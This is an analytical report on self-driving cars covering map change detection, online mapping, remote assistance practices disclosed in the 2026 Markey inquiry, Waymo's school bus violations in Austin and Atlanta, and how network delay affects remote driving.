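In *Trust, but Verify* (2021), Lambert and Hays released the first public collection of real map changes. They searched thousands of hours of driving by the fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, and assembled 1,043 recordings from six American cities. Over 200 of these contained a real change to lane markings or crossings.

They also measured how often streets change by dividing each city into squares 30 metres across and counting how many changed within five months. In Pittsburgh, about 7 in every 1,000 squares changed, while in Palo Alto fewer than 1 in 1,000 did. Overall, a car entering a square had about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finding a changed lane or crossing.

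A single car rarely enters a changed square, but a fleet does so often. Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, Electrek, 2026). At the 2021 rate, a fleet driving that far would enter changed squares more than 11,000 times a week if nobody updated its map.

To detect changes automatically, Lambert and Hays trained neural networks to compare a camera image with a drawing of the map from the same viewpoint. They had too few real changes to train on, so they made artificial ones by editing correct maps, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a cycle lane. They kept the real changes for testing.

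The best network averaged 72% accuracy across changed and unchanged scenes, where guessing would score 50%. Results also depended heavily on how realistic the test was. One design scored 81% in validation but did no better than guessing on the final test, which used real changes. Lambert and Hays concluded that such models were still far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

Because changes are rare, that gap is wider than it appears from the 72% figure. The best network caught 67% of changed scenes but also raised false alarms on 22% of unchanged ones. If only 1 square in 18,000 has changed, it would raise about 6,000 false alarms for each correct one. A working system could do better by combining many images of the same place, but it would have to raise vastly fewer false alarms before a car could stop for each of them.

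Lambert and Hays left out temporary changes, such as coned-off lanes, because they thought the car's object detection should handle those. The freeway closures that Waymo's cars mishandled in 2026 were also temporary, so even a perfect detector of repainted lanes would not have been enough to prevent the errors.

Later work has concentrated on using many cars to keep maps up to date. *RTMap (2025)* combines localisation, change detection and map building in one system, and updates the stored map with readings from repeated trips. *CleanMAP (2025)* scores the reliability of each car's images before merging them, and its examples include junctions where lane lines had shifted. *SceneEdited (2025)* is a city-scale test set for updating the 3D layer of a map, which had received much less attention than the labelled layer.

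Waiting for several cars to report the same change reduces false alarms. *How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions*, from the commercial map supplier HERE, explains that the system can usually discount a difference that one car reports if others passing the same place don't report it. However, the first few cars still have to handle the change on their own. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving (2025)* describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem.

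### Building the map while driving

A car could avoid stale maps by drawing its own as it drives, which researchers call online mapping. A neural network takes images from cameras all around the car and outputs the nearby lane lines, road edges and crossings.

Two public datasets dominate the research. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 recordings of about 15 seconds each from six American cities. The usual score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a system finds more of the true lines and predicts fewer false ones. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true one is within a set limit, and researchers average the results for limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

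For years, test scores were too high because researchers trained and tested on many of the same streets. *MapLightning* (Zheng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) puts the overlap at 79.4% for the original nuScenes split and 45.0% for Argoverse 2. According to *D2HDMap* (2026), a network can do well on such a test by memorising the map, which doesn't help it on a new street.

Zheng and colleagues therefore tested on separate areas, where the overlap was under 1%. Their system scored 35.3 on nuScenes and 63.3 on Argoverse 2, up from 27.5 and 53.1 for the best earlier methods they tested. On the usual nuScenes division, *GaussianMap (2026)* lists a score of 66.7 for a method that uses cameras and lidar. The methods differ, so the gap between 66.7 and 35.3 doesn't measure memorisation exactly, but the lower score is a more realistic guide to performance on unfamiliar streets.

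Even a high score would not make these maps equal to stored ones, because the loosest limit allows an error of 1.5 metres, almost half a lane. The system by Zheng and colleagues scored only 28.3 on nuScenes for lane dividers, which a car needs most for steering. Cameras also miss anything hidden from view, so some researchers give the network a cheaper prior, such as the satellite images in *SatMap (2026)*.

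These results don't show that Tesla's approach fails. The nuScenes dataset contains less than six hours of driving, while Tesla trains its software on data from a large fleet of customers' cars. A car can also drive well without producing a clean map if its software learns directly which path to take.

Better maps may also help with some tasks less than others. Zheng and colleagues fed maps from several systems to software that predicts where other vehicles will go. Moving from an older system to theirs raised the map score from 18.0 to 32.4, but the share of predictions that missed fell only from 12.7% to 11.7%.

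### The dispute over maps

Fortune (2025) reported that Zoox, like Waymo, maps a city before testing there. In an April 2026 job notice, *Software Engineer* (2026), Zoox calls high-definition maps "foundational" and seeks help mapping new cities and updating existing maps. The argument for maps is that a car should use everything it can know in advance, and that a map gives the software an independent check on its sensors.

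Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras and use only an ordinary navigation map to plan routes. In China, Huawei and the carmakers XPeng and Li Auto have promoted city driving without high-definition maps since 2023 or 2024, mainly as driver assistance in private cars with a person supervising. XPeng said in November 2025 that its planned robotaxis would not use them either. The approach appeals to companies because they can cover a whole country without surveying it, and their cars can't follow outdated lanes from a stored map.

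Some companies take a position in between. Kodiak, which develops self-driving lorries, uses what it calls sparse maps and argues that a map with less information has less that can be wrong. Kodiak says that when its lorries detect new roadworks, they can follow the lane markings and then share a corrected map with the fleet.

People often confuse the argument over maps with arguments over sensors and software design. In August 2026 Waymo published a list of lessons from its driverless work (covered in Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo wrote that cameras alone can't deliver safe autonomy at full scale, and it warned against neural networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands. A company could agree with both points and still stop using detailed maps.

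Waymo's software also relies heavily on learning. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in early 2026 that Waymo trains its system from sensor input to driving decisions, then adds explicit information about roads, signs and speed limits. Dolgov argued that this structure makes simulation more efficient and allows extra safety checks while the car drives. A stored map is a convenient source of the added information, though a good enough online map, built by the car itself, could supply much of it.

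### Evidence that would help to decide it

Map-free driving should have its clearest advantage in the cost of entering a city, but recording the streets may be a small part of that cost. An area of 60 square miles might contain 1,200 miles of street. Driving each street three times at 15 mph would take one driver 240 hours, or six working weeks. Waymo's launch in Denver took a year, so most of that time must have gone on other work, such as labelling the map, winter preparation and testing. Dolgov lists validation among the jobs that remain in each new place, and a company without maps would still have to do that.

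The record so far is mixed. Tesla needed nearly a year to widen its Austin area from 20 to about 245 square miles, as Electrek (2026) reported in April. Its Houston area then grew about tenfold in six months, from roughly 25 square miles. Waymo, which uses detailed maps, added about as much territory in one week in October. Area is a poor measure of cost because it leaves out how many cars were driverless and how much work each square mile took. Spending on labelling, map maintenance and testing would be a better measure.

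Lambert reported that Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles since 2020, and that Tesla's best week had reached 558,000 across all its markets. Tesla's mileage is enough to show that a company can run driverless cars without high-definition maps. But comparing the two fleets can't show whether maps make driving safer, because the fleets also differ in their sensors, software and streets.

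A more direct test would measure how the cars perform on recently changed roads. Researchers could send both kinds of car, without warning, through streets that a city had just repainted, and count lane departures, needless stops and requests for help. They would also need to test the cars on unchanged streets for comparison, because a car that stops at every doubtful line would otherwise look careful.

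A company could test its own map by replaying recorded trips in simulation, once with the correct map, once with a stale one and once with none. If the sensors and software stayed the same, any difference in the driving would come from the map. The trips would have to come from streets that were absent from the training data, because the software might otherwise have memorised the layout that the test withholds.

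## How a car asks a remote assistant for help

Much of the public information about remote assistance dates from February and March 2026, when seven companies answered questions from Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. The published file of replies contains the response from Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*), followed by letters from May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Waymo's letter and the company's 2024 explainer, *Fleet response*, give the fullest account of a single request.

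### One request from start to finish

If a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern and its software can't determine which lane they close, the car sends a request to a remote assistance centre. Waymo's agents wait for these requests and don't monitor particular vehicles.

Waymo says in its letter that the car asks for assistance in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if it could confidently go on alone. Some requests have little to do with the road, such as checking whether the cabin is empty or clean.

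The car keeps control while it waits for an answer, and may slow down, stop or carry on. Often the scene changes and the car no longer needs help. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, so the number of requests would be much higher than the number of times a person's advice changes what the car does.

Meanwhile, a dispatch system looks for a free agent certified for that type of request. Waymo tests agents separately on each type, and an agent's account gives access only to the tools for the tests they have passed. A senior group called the Event Response Team handles crashes, contact with the police and towing.

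The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D drawing of what the software has detected around the car. The agent can also rewind the video to see what happened before they joined, such as whether a lorry has been standing there for a minute or has just pulled up. Zoox's agents can also see what the car intends to do next.

The agent can answer in several ways, and some of them leave the software much more to decide than others:

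| Kind of answer | Example | What the software still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Whether a bus has its signals on | Route, speed and timing |
| Choice among options | Which lane the cones close, or which lane to use | Route within the lane, speed and timing |
| Drawn path | A way round a lorry on a narrow street | Whether to accept the path, speed and timing |
| New goal | A different place to stop | How to get there |

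In an example from Waymo's explainer, a car met a truck on a blocked, narrow street, and the agent drew a path that took the car onto a private driveway to make room. Waymo's cars don't normally cross private driveways, so the software would not have chosen this route by itself.

A car may need a remote assistant to tell it where to move after a crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in the travel lane. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Waymo agent called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb.

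The software compares the agent's answer with what the sensors detect at that moment. Waymo's letter describes a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, then rejoins the road at the agent's suggestion. If no suggestion works, the car stays put and Waymo may have to send somebody to drive it away.

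Waymo says its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Once the car has moved off, the agent returns to the pool without seeing how the advice turns out, and the next request may come from another city. Waymo logs every exchange and reviews a sample, and agents who make a mistake lose their certificate until they are retrained.

### How the seven companies compare

All seven companies told Markey that their software does the driving and that staff give advice. The details differ more than that suggests.

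| Company | Who starts the contact | What the person may change | Where staff sit | Driving licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Car | Answers to questions, choice of lane, proposed path | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | Required, but Philippine staff hold a Philippine one |
| Zoox | Car | Reading of the scene, proposed path | Several US centres | Required |
| Aurora (lorries) | Lorry | Information and advice only | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US |
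| May Mobility | Car proposes a choice, though staff may also start sessions | Approval of the car's choice, or another suggestion | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US |
| Motional | Car | Approval of the car's plan, or another path | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions |
| Nuro | Car | Limited, structured input | US, cities not given | US |
| Tesla | Car or rider | Path, destination, short nudges, door locks, reboots, and low-speed driving as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto | US, held for at least three years |

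Tesla's staff can do the most, since they can change the car's path and, when everything else has failed, steer it themselves at up to 10 mph. If a Waymo car is stopped in a lane on a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used this option outside training.

May Mobility and Motional leave more of the planning to the car, which works out a plan outside its usual behaviour and asks a person to approve it. This makes the agent's job quicker, but the agent may also be more likely to approve a bad plan, since approving a plan takes less thought than making one.

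Some companies' wording makes it unclear whether their staff only help cars or also supervise them. Zoox says its agents monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. Nuro calls its staff "remote assistants who supervise vehicles", and May Mobility mentions the rate at which its team "initiates sessions". These may only be loose phrases, but a car under continuous supervision would not be driverless.

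The reasons cars request remote help have changed as the software has improved. Motional says about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles, and that the figure is now about 6%, after advances in lane changing and avoidance. These are shares of all requests, so they don't show whether Motional's cars request help less often.

### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

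Waymo said in its letter that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any moment, roughly half of them in the Philippines. The agents work for outside vendors under Waymo's supervision. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses staff abroad, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry.

Markey's staff object to this because signals take longer to travel to the Philippines and back, and because foreign laws may govern the centres instead of American rules on data and security. Their strongest objection is that people who influence cars on American roads should have passed an American driving test, since road rules differ between countries.

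Waymo answers that network quality matters more than distance, and that an agent who gives advice doesn't need to react in a fraction of a second. Its Philippine staff must have a clean driving record and good English, pass drug tests and learn the road rules of the places they serve. Waymo retrains them every six months and keeps the most complex work in the United States. It also says that centres in different regions can cover for one another if one goes down.

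By Waymo's own figures, delay differs between its centres, but the difference is small compared with the seconds an agent spends looking and answering. The objection about licences is harder to dismiss. A person who learned to drive in Manila may never have had to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. Waymo can teach that rule, but it would then be both teacher and examiner, whereas the state runs driving tests.

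The best-documented case of a remote assistant's wrong answer came from a centre in Novi, Michigan. Markey's staff cite that case and ask whether the agent had a US licence, although investigators placed the agent in Michigan. One case isn't enough to show that Philippine agents are as accurate as American ones, and Waymo has published no error rate for either group.

### What the outside audit covered

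Waymo's letter also cites an independent audit from 2025, in which TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, reviewed Waymo's training and procedures and spent several days at one remote assistance centre. TÜV SÜD also examined whether the agents were assisting the cars or driving them remotely. Waymo reports that its policies and practices matched the best-practice document of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group within SAE's organisation, and that as far as it knows no other company has gone through such an audit.

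The audit is good evidence that Waymo's agents don't secretly steer the cars, since an outsider watched them work. It is weaker evidence that their advice is good. The industry wrote the standard used in the audit, and Aurora told Markey that it had led the work on the definitions. Waymo's summary doesn't include how often agents answered correctly. Wrong advice still counts as remote assistance, so a centre could meet the definition even if its agents made many mistakes.

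### Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The arm is a folding stop sign on the driver's side of the bus. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke this rule.

Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and make it drive on to clear the road.

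Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had folded back. In another case, which was reported in the news, a car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

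On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. The update reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November Waymo also wrote to the school district in Austin, Texas, to reassure it that software updates were in place.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, about one and a half a week. Five happened after Waymo's letter, which had told the district that the problem was dealt with. In one of the five, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update, since the rollout lasted until 17 November.

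The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. On 24 November Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request.

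Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. By the time it filed, every car had the new software. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers did.

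In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses and the criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may go on. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during the incidents.

### The question asked on 12 January 2026

Less than six weeks later, an agent's answer led a car to pass a stopped school bus. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, the bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo car coming the other way on the undivided road was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes what happened next.

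Three other cars passed the bus from behind in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. The agent in Novi replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause or explained why the agent answered no. The pictures may have been poor, or the agent may have misread the scene or the question. Transmission delay is an unlikely explanation, since the car had stopped for the bus and the arms were still out when the car left.

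Two days later, another incident in Austin involved a bus on a special-needs route. Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January. Atlanta's school district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars away at the start and end of the school day.

The failure on 12 January differed from the one Waymo had recalled its cars to fix. In the autumn, the software had stopped for a bus and then wrongly classified it as an obstruction. In January, the software stopped the car but could not reliably identify what was ahead, so it sent a question to a remote agent and relied on the agent's false answer. A software change that keeps a car behind school buses doesn't help if an agent has told the car that the bus isn't loading.

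On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. NHTSA said in its notice that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that schools in Atlanta had recorded six violations.

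NHTSA probably counted more violations than the published cases show. Austin's figures include 14 violations up to 5 November 2025. If NHTSA counted all of them, at least 15 more must have happened after the fix for most of the total to have come after it. Austin reported only four new violations between its letter of 20 November and late January.

The fix may have helped even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the period since the fix was nearly a year. Waymo's cars also drove far more miles in that period, so the rate per mile may well have fallen. Still, the violations continued after Waymo had said that the problem was solved.

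Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation depends on someone catching the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. Atlanta's reports relied on people who happened to see the cars, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. Even Waymo's first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

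Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, wrote this early in the NTSB's investigation. By then he had counted two failed fixes, and he estimated very roughly that Waymo's cars were passing stopped buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo had claimed to be better than human drivers. Settling the point would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had met, a number that NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025. Human drivers set a low standard, as on East Oltorf Street, where five other vehicles passed the bus.

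Koopman was more concerned with what a company should do before it has fixed a known fault. Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours or used bus-tracking software to steer the cars away from buses. As far as he knew, it had done neither. A reader replied that cars that are safer overall may be worth having even if they are worse in a few rare situations. That is a fair argument for keeping the service running, but a weaker one against pausing it near schools for a few hours a day.

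### Checking a path and checking a fact

Every company told Markey that its cars will not follow unsafe advice. The claim is credible for one kind of advice, a path drawn by an agent. The software can test the path because it has the path's location and can detect what is on it.

Suppose an agent suggests that a car pass a parked lorry by using 20 metres of the oncoming lane, which takes five seconds. A cyclist is coming the other way, 40 metres off, at six metres a second. In five seconds the cyclist would cover 30 metres and the car 20, which together is more than the gap between them, so they would meet before the car was back in its lane. The car can calculate this itself and wait, however confident the agent was. Waymo's video example with the cyclist is similar, as is Motional's example of a car refusing to drive a path with an object in it.

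The car can test much less when the assistant answers a question about a fact. The path past the bus on East Oltorf Street may have been clear, in which case a collision check would have passed it. The law required the car to stay where it was only if the signals were on, and the car had asked about the signals because its own evidence was not good enough.

The same rule for combining evidence that cars use to find their position shows how much the answer counts. Take invented numbers. The software thinks there is a 60% chance that the signals are on, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the agent says no, the chance that the signals are on becomes

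0.60 × 0.02 / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 3%

So the one-word answer changes the software's estimate from "probably on" to "almost certainly off". If the software had put the probability that the signals were on at 99%, the same answer would have lowered it to 67%, and the car should have stayed put, though it would have had little reason to ask.

Even a 3% risk may be too high. If driving past a loading bus does, on average, a thousand times as much harm as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are on is below 0.1%. If a second agent who hasn't seen the first answer also said no, the chance would drop to about 0.06%, assuming the two make mistakes independently. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake, so the real figure would be higher.

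The software could also keep the car stopped as long as the cameras detected anything like an extended stop arm, whatever the agent said. But the car might then sit for a long time behind a broken-down bus, or something that only looks like a bus, and remote assistance exists to resolve such situations. Waymo hasn't published how its software weighs an agent's answer against the car's sensor data, or whether it has changed this since January.

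Waymo says it tests, with every software release, that the car refuses unsafe path suggestions. The companies' promises are probably true for paths that lead to a collision. The January case shows that they don't hold for every wrong answer, a distinction the companies don't make in their letters.

### Advice, or a hidden part of the driving

Markey had compared remote assistants to the dispatchers who support airline flights. Waymo rejected the comparison in its letter and in a blog post published the same day, *Advice, not control* (2026). Its head of operations, a former naval pilot, argued that flight dispatchers follow a journey from beginning to end, while Waymo's agents answer one question and move on. Aurora made a similar comparison itself, likening its staff to the dispatchers who give information to human lorry drivers.

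The companies say the software is always the driver because it decides how and when the car moves. If no remote agent answers, the car must still be able to reach a safe stop, so the lack of an answer delays the trip but doesn't make it dangerous. Aurora has made the ability to stop safely without help a safety requirement for its lorries.

Markey's staff draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They argue that if cars need human judgement to get through difficult situations, people supply part of what the companies sell as autonomy. They also see a car pulling over when it loses its connection as a sign that it depends on its remote assistants. That goes too far, because a car that can stop safely on its own needs help only to finish the trip.

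The East Oltorf Street incident doesn't fit either account well. The car had acted correctly before it asked, and without an agent it would presumably have waited longer. Yet the agent's "No" determined whether the car passed the bus. Recognising a stopped school bus is part of the driving task, but the agent only gave the car information, so the exchange counts as remote assistance under SAE's standard.

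The label matters less than how often a remote assistant's answer decides something the car can't check for itself. Waymo knows how often this happens with its own cars, but it treats figures on how often assistants' input changes a car's plan as a trade secret.

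## Remote driving and the effect of delay

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates a car over a mobile network, usually from an office with a steering wheel, pedals and several screens. Any delay in the video or the commands therefore changes how the car moves. If the delay is a quarter of a second, the car keeps going for that long after the remote driver brakes. The same delay matters little when a remote assistant gives advice, because the assistant takes seconds to answer anyway.

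### Where the delay comes from

A camera on the car captures a frame, and an onboard computer compresses it, because a mobile network can't carry raw video from several cameras. The frame travels over the network to the office, where another computer decompresses it and a screen displays it. The remote driver notices something, decides what to do and moves the wheel or a pedal. The command travels back over the network, and the car's steering or brakes carry it out. Engineers usually count the driver's reaction time separately and call the rest of the delay latency.

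Neumeier (2023), in *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios*, worked out a delay budget for the German city of Ingolstadt. The network round trip took 55 milliseconds (ms), lost data packets added 20 ms, and the car's sensors and controls added 125 ms, for a total of 200 ms. On these figures, even a perfect network would remove less than half of the delay.

Other equipment is slower. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) measured 413 ms between a turn of the wheel and the result on the screen, in a simulator whose video ran on a single computer. In the real-vehicle tests of *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the steering sometimes took up to 750 ms to follow a command, and the researchers considered the system safe below 20 km/h (12 mph).

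Mobile network delay also varies by place and from moment to moment. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite one set of drives in American cities in which the 4G delay averaged 82 ms, and an OECD study that recorded delays of up to 358 ms in the United States.

### How far the car travels in that time

If the delay is 250 ms each way, a remotely driven car takes half a second to respond to something new in front of its camera, even if the remote driver reacts instantly. In that time, the car travels 5.6 metres at 25 mph and 2.2 metres at 10 mph.

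| Speed | 200 ms round trip | 300 ms round trip | 500 ms round trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 mph | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | 0.4 m |
| 10 mph | 0.9 m | 1.3 m | 2.2 m |
| 25 mph | 2.2 m | 3.4 m | 5.6 m |
| 35 mph | 3.1 m | 4.7 m | 7.8 m |

A remote driver can make up for this by driving more slowly. Suppose a driver in the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 25 mph, the car stops in about 20 metres. A remote driver with the same reaction time and a half-second delay would have to drive at about 21 mph to stop in the same distance. Neumeier did a similar calculation for a real route through Ingolstadt and found that a 200 ms delay required a speed of 42 km/h instead of 45.

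Delay affects steering more, because steering needs constant small corrections. The remote driver turns the wheel, sees no effect for half a second and turns it further. By then the first turn has taken effect, so the car swings too far. Drivers can avoid this by waiting to see the effect of each correction, but then they have to drive slowly.

### The companies' figures

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies for their delays in 2026 and published these one-way figures:

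| Company | Usual delay, one way | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | None given | None given |

Waymo says distance matters little, because its American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. But distance does matter over an ocean, since light takes about 60 ms to travel 12,000 km of optical fibre. That would account for more than half of the extra 100 ms to the Philippines.

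Markey's staff compared these figures with research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, though they acknowledged that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. The 300 ms in the research is a round trip, while the companies' figures are one-way. Doubling them gives 300 ms for Waymo's American centres, 400 ms for Nuro and 500 ms for Waymo's Philippine centres, so both companies would be at or over 300 ms if their staff drove the cars instead of advising them. Tesla, whose staff may drive, gave no figure.

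The companies may also have measured latency differently. Waymo defines it as the time needed to transmit information between the agent and the car, which may leave out delays from the camera, video compression and the screen.

### The experiment behind the 300 ms limit

The limit comes from a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and five colleagues. They put 28 licensed drivers in a simulator with three monitors, a steering wheel and pedals, and added a delay of 0, 150 or 300 ms in each direction. The round-trip delays were therefore 0, 300 and 600 ms, plus 67 ms from the simulator itself.

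Each person drove a gently curving road, weaved between pylons on a bend and parked between other cars. Delay did the most harm among the pylons, where average speed fell from about 12 mph with no added delay to 11 mph at 300 ms and 9 mph at 600 ms. Drivers also turned the wheel significantly further with each increase in delay, and at 600 ms the typical driver reached the simulator's steering limit. On the curving road, 300 ms made little difference to how well they steered, but 600 ms made them drift more within the lane. Neither delay had a significant effect on parking, which was done at under 3 mph. The drivers' ratings of how demanding the work felt rose from 4.5 with no added delay to 7.5 at 300 ms and 13 at 600 ms.

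Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms was good enough for skilled, trained remote drivers, so calling such a delay "dangerous" overstates the evidence. The experiment measured speed, steering and lane position, not collisions, and its drivers had only a short practice run. Researchers also confuse one-way and round-trip delays. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues summarise the result as little harm at 150 ms and clear harm at 300 ms, which are the one-way settings.

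### Later experiments

Later studies have not agreed on how much delay is acceptable. Jernberg and Andersson (2025), in *Operating in the Unknown*, found that some researchers consider anything above 170 ms harmful, while others accept 250 ms, 300 ms for a skilled driver, or 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed. Researchers seem to agree that nobody can manage continuous driving above 700 ms. Lim, Hwang and colleagues tested 20 people at delays from 0 to 900 ms and found that performance held steady up to 300 ms.

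In three simulator experiments by Jernberg and Andersson, 114 people coped well with delays of up to 289 ms while driving through hazards such as a child running out from behind a bus. The researchers did not tell 88 of them about the delay. Only three of those mentioned it, and two of the three raced cars competitively online. Others blamed stiff brakes or their own tiredness. Drivers who knew about the delay did no better than those who didn't. However, everyone drove the same course repeatedly and learned where the hazards were, which may have masked some of the delay's effect.

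In the fourth experiment, 18 people drove a real vehicle on a test track from a laboratory 36 km away. The shortest round-trip delay the team could achieve was 155 ms. Most drivers noticed something different at 495 ms, though one noticed nothing. The track had no other traffic, so the experiment couldn't show how they would have handled a pedestrian. These results suggest that a company needs software to measure the delay and shouldn't rely on its remote drivers to report a slow connection.

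Trautmannsheimer and colleagues tested longer delays, of roughly 500 to 700 ms in total. Their 25 participants dealt with roadworks, a broken railway crossing and people stepping off a bus. At the longer delay, drivers kept nearly the same speed but made more steering corrections. They also crashed 2.3 times as often, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. The team reports a faster heart rate as a sign of strain, but this result is doubtful because the paper's table also shows longer gaps between heartbeats, which would mean a slower heart rate.

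Video quality mattered as well. With 300 ms of added delay and a moderately compressed picture, people drove as fast as they did under the best conditions. The team could not show the same for a heavily compressed picture. A weak signal can both delay and degrade a remote driver's video.

A varying delay should be harder to handle than a steady one, since a driver can learn to anticipate a steady delay. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites several earlier studies that support this. Neumeier's experiment did not confirm it, but he tested the steady delay on one road and the varying delay on another, and he cautioned readers about the result.

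### Who drives cars remotely

Tesla told Markey in a letter that its staff may take over driving remotely only as a last resort, when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. Elsewhere in the letter, it says the car must be stationary. The software then enforces the 10 mph cap, limits acceleration, and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. This is meant to let Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for staff or the emergency services to reach it.

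The 10 mph cap is consistent with the research, since it is below the 12 mph judged safe in the 5G tests with a much slower steering response. Even with a one-second delay, the car would travel only 4.5 metres, about its own length, before responding. But that is too far if a pedestrian steps out two metres ahead. The risk depends largely on how poor a connection Tesla's check will accept, which the company hasn't published.

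Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car out of a fast lane. The car creeps forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the wheels at fixed steering angles. Nobody steers continuously, so the car can't weave, and it travels less than half a metre during a half-second delay. Waymo doesn't count this as remote driving, but it comes close because a person decides when the car moves and roughly where it goes.

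Little public evidence exists about remote driving in Chinese fleets. Waymo told Markey that, unlike "other U.S. and Chinese companies", it has never used remote driving. Waymo competes with those companies, and it didn't name them in its letter or say how often their staff drive cars remotely.

The Berlin company Vay's whole business is remote driving. In Las Vegas, its staff remotely drive an empty car to a customer, who then drives it like any rental car. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) report that the service they studied operated only in daylight, without rain, snow or ice, on roads with speed limits of up to 35 mph and a good enough mobile connection.

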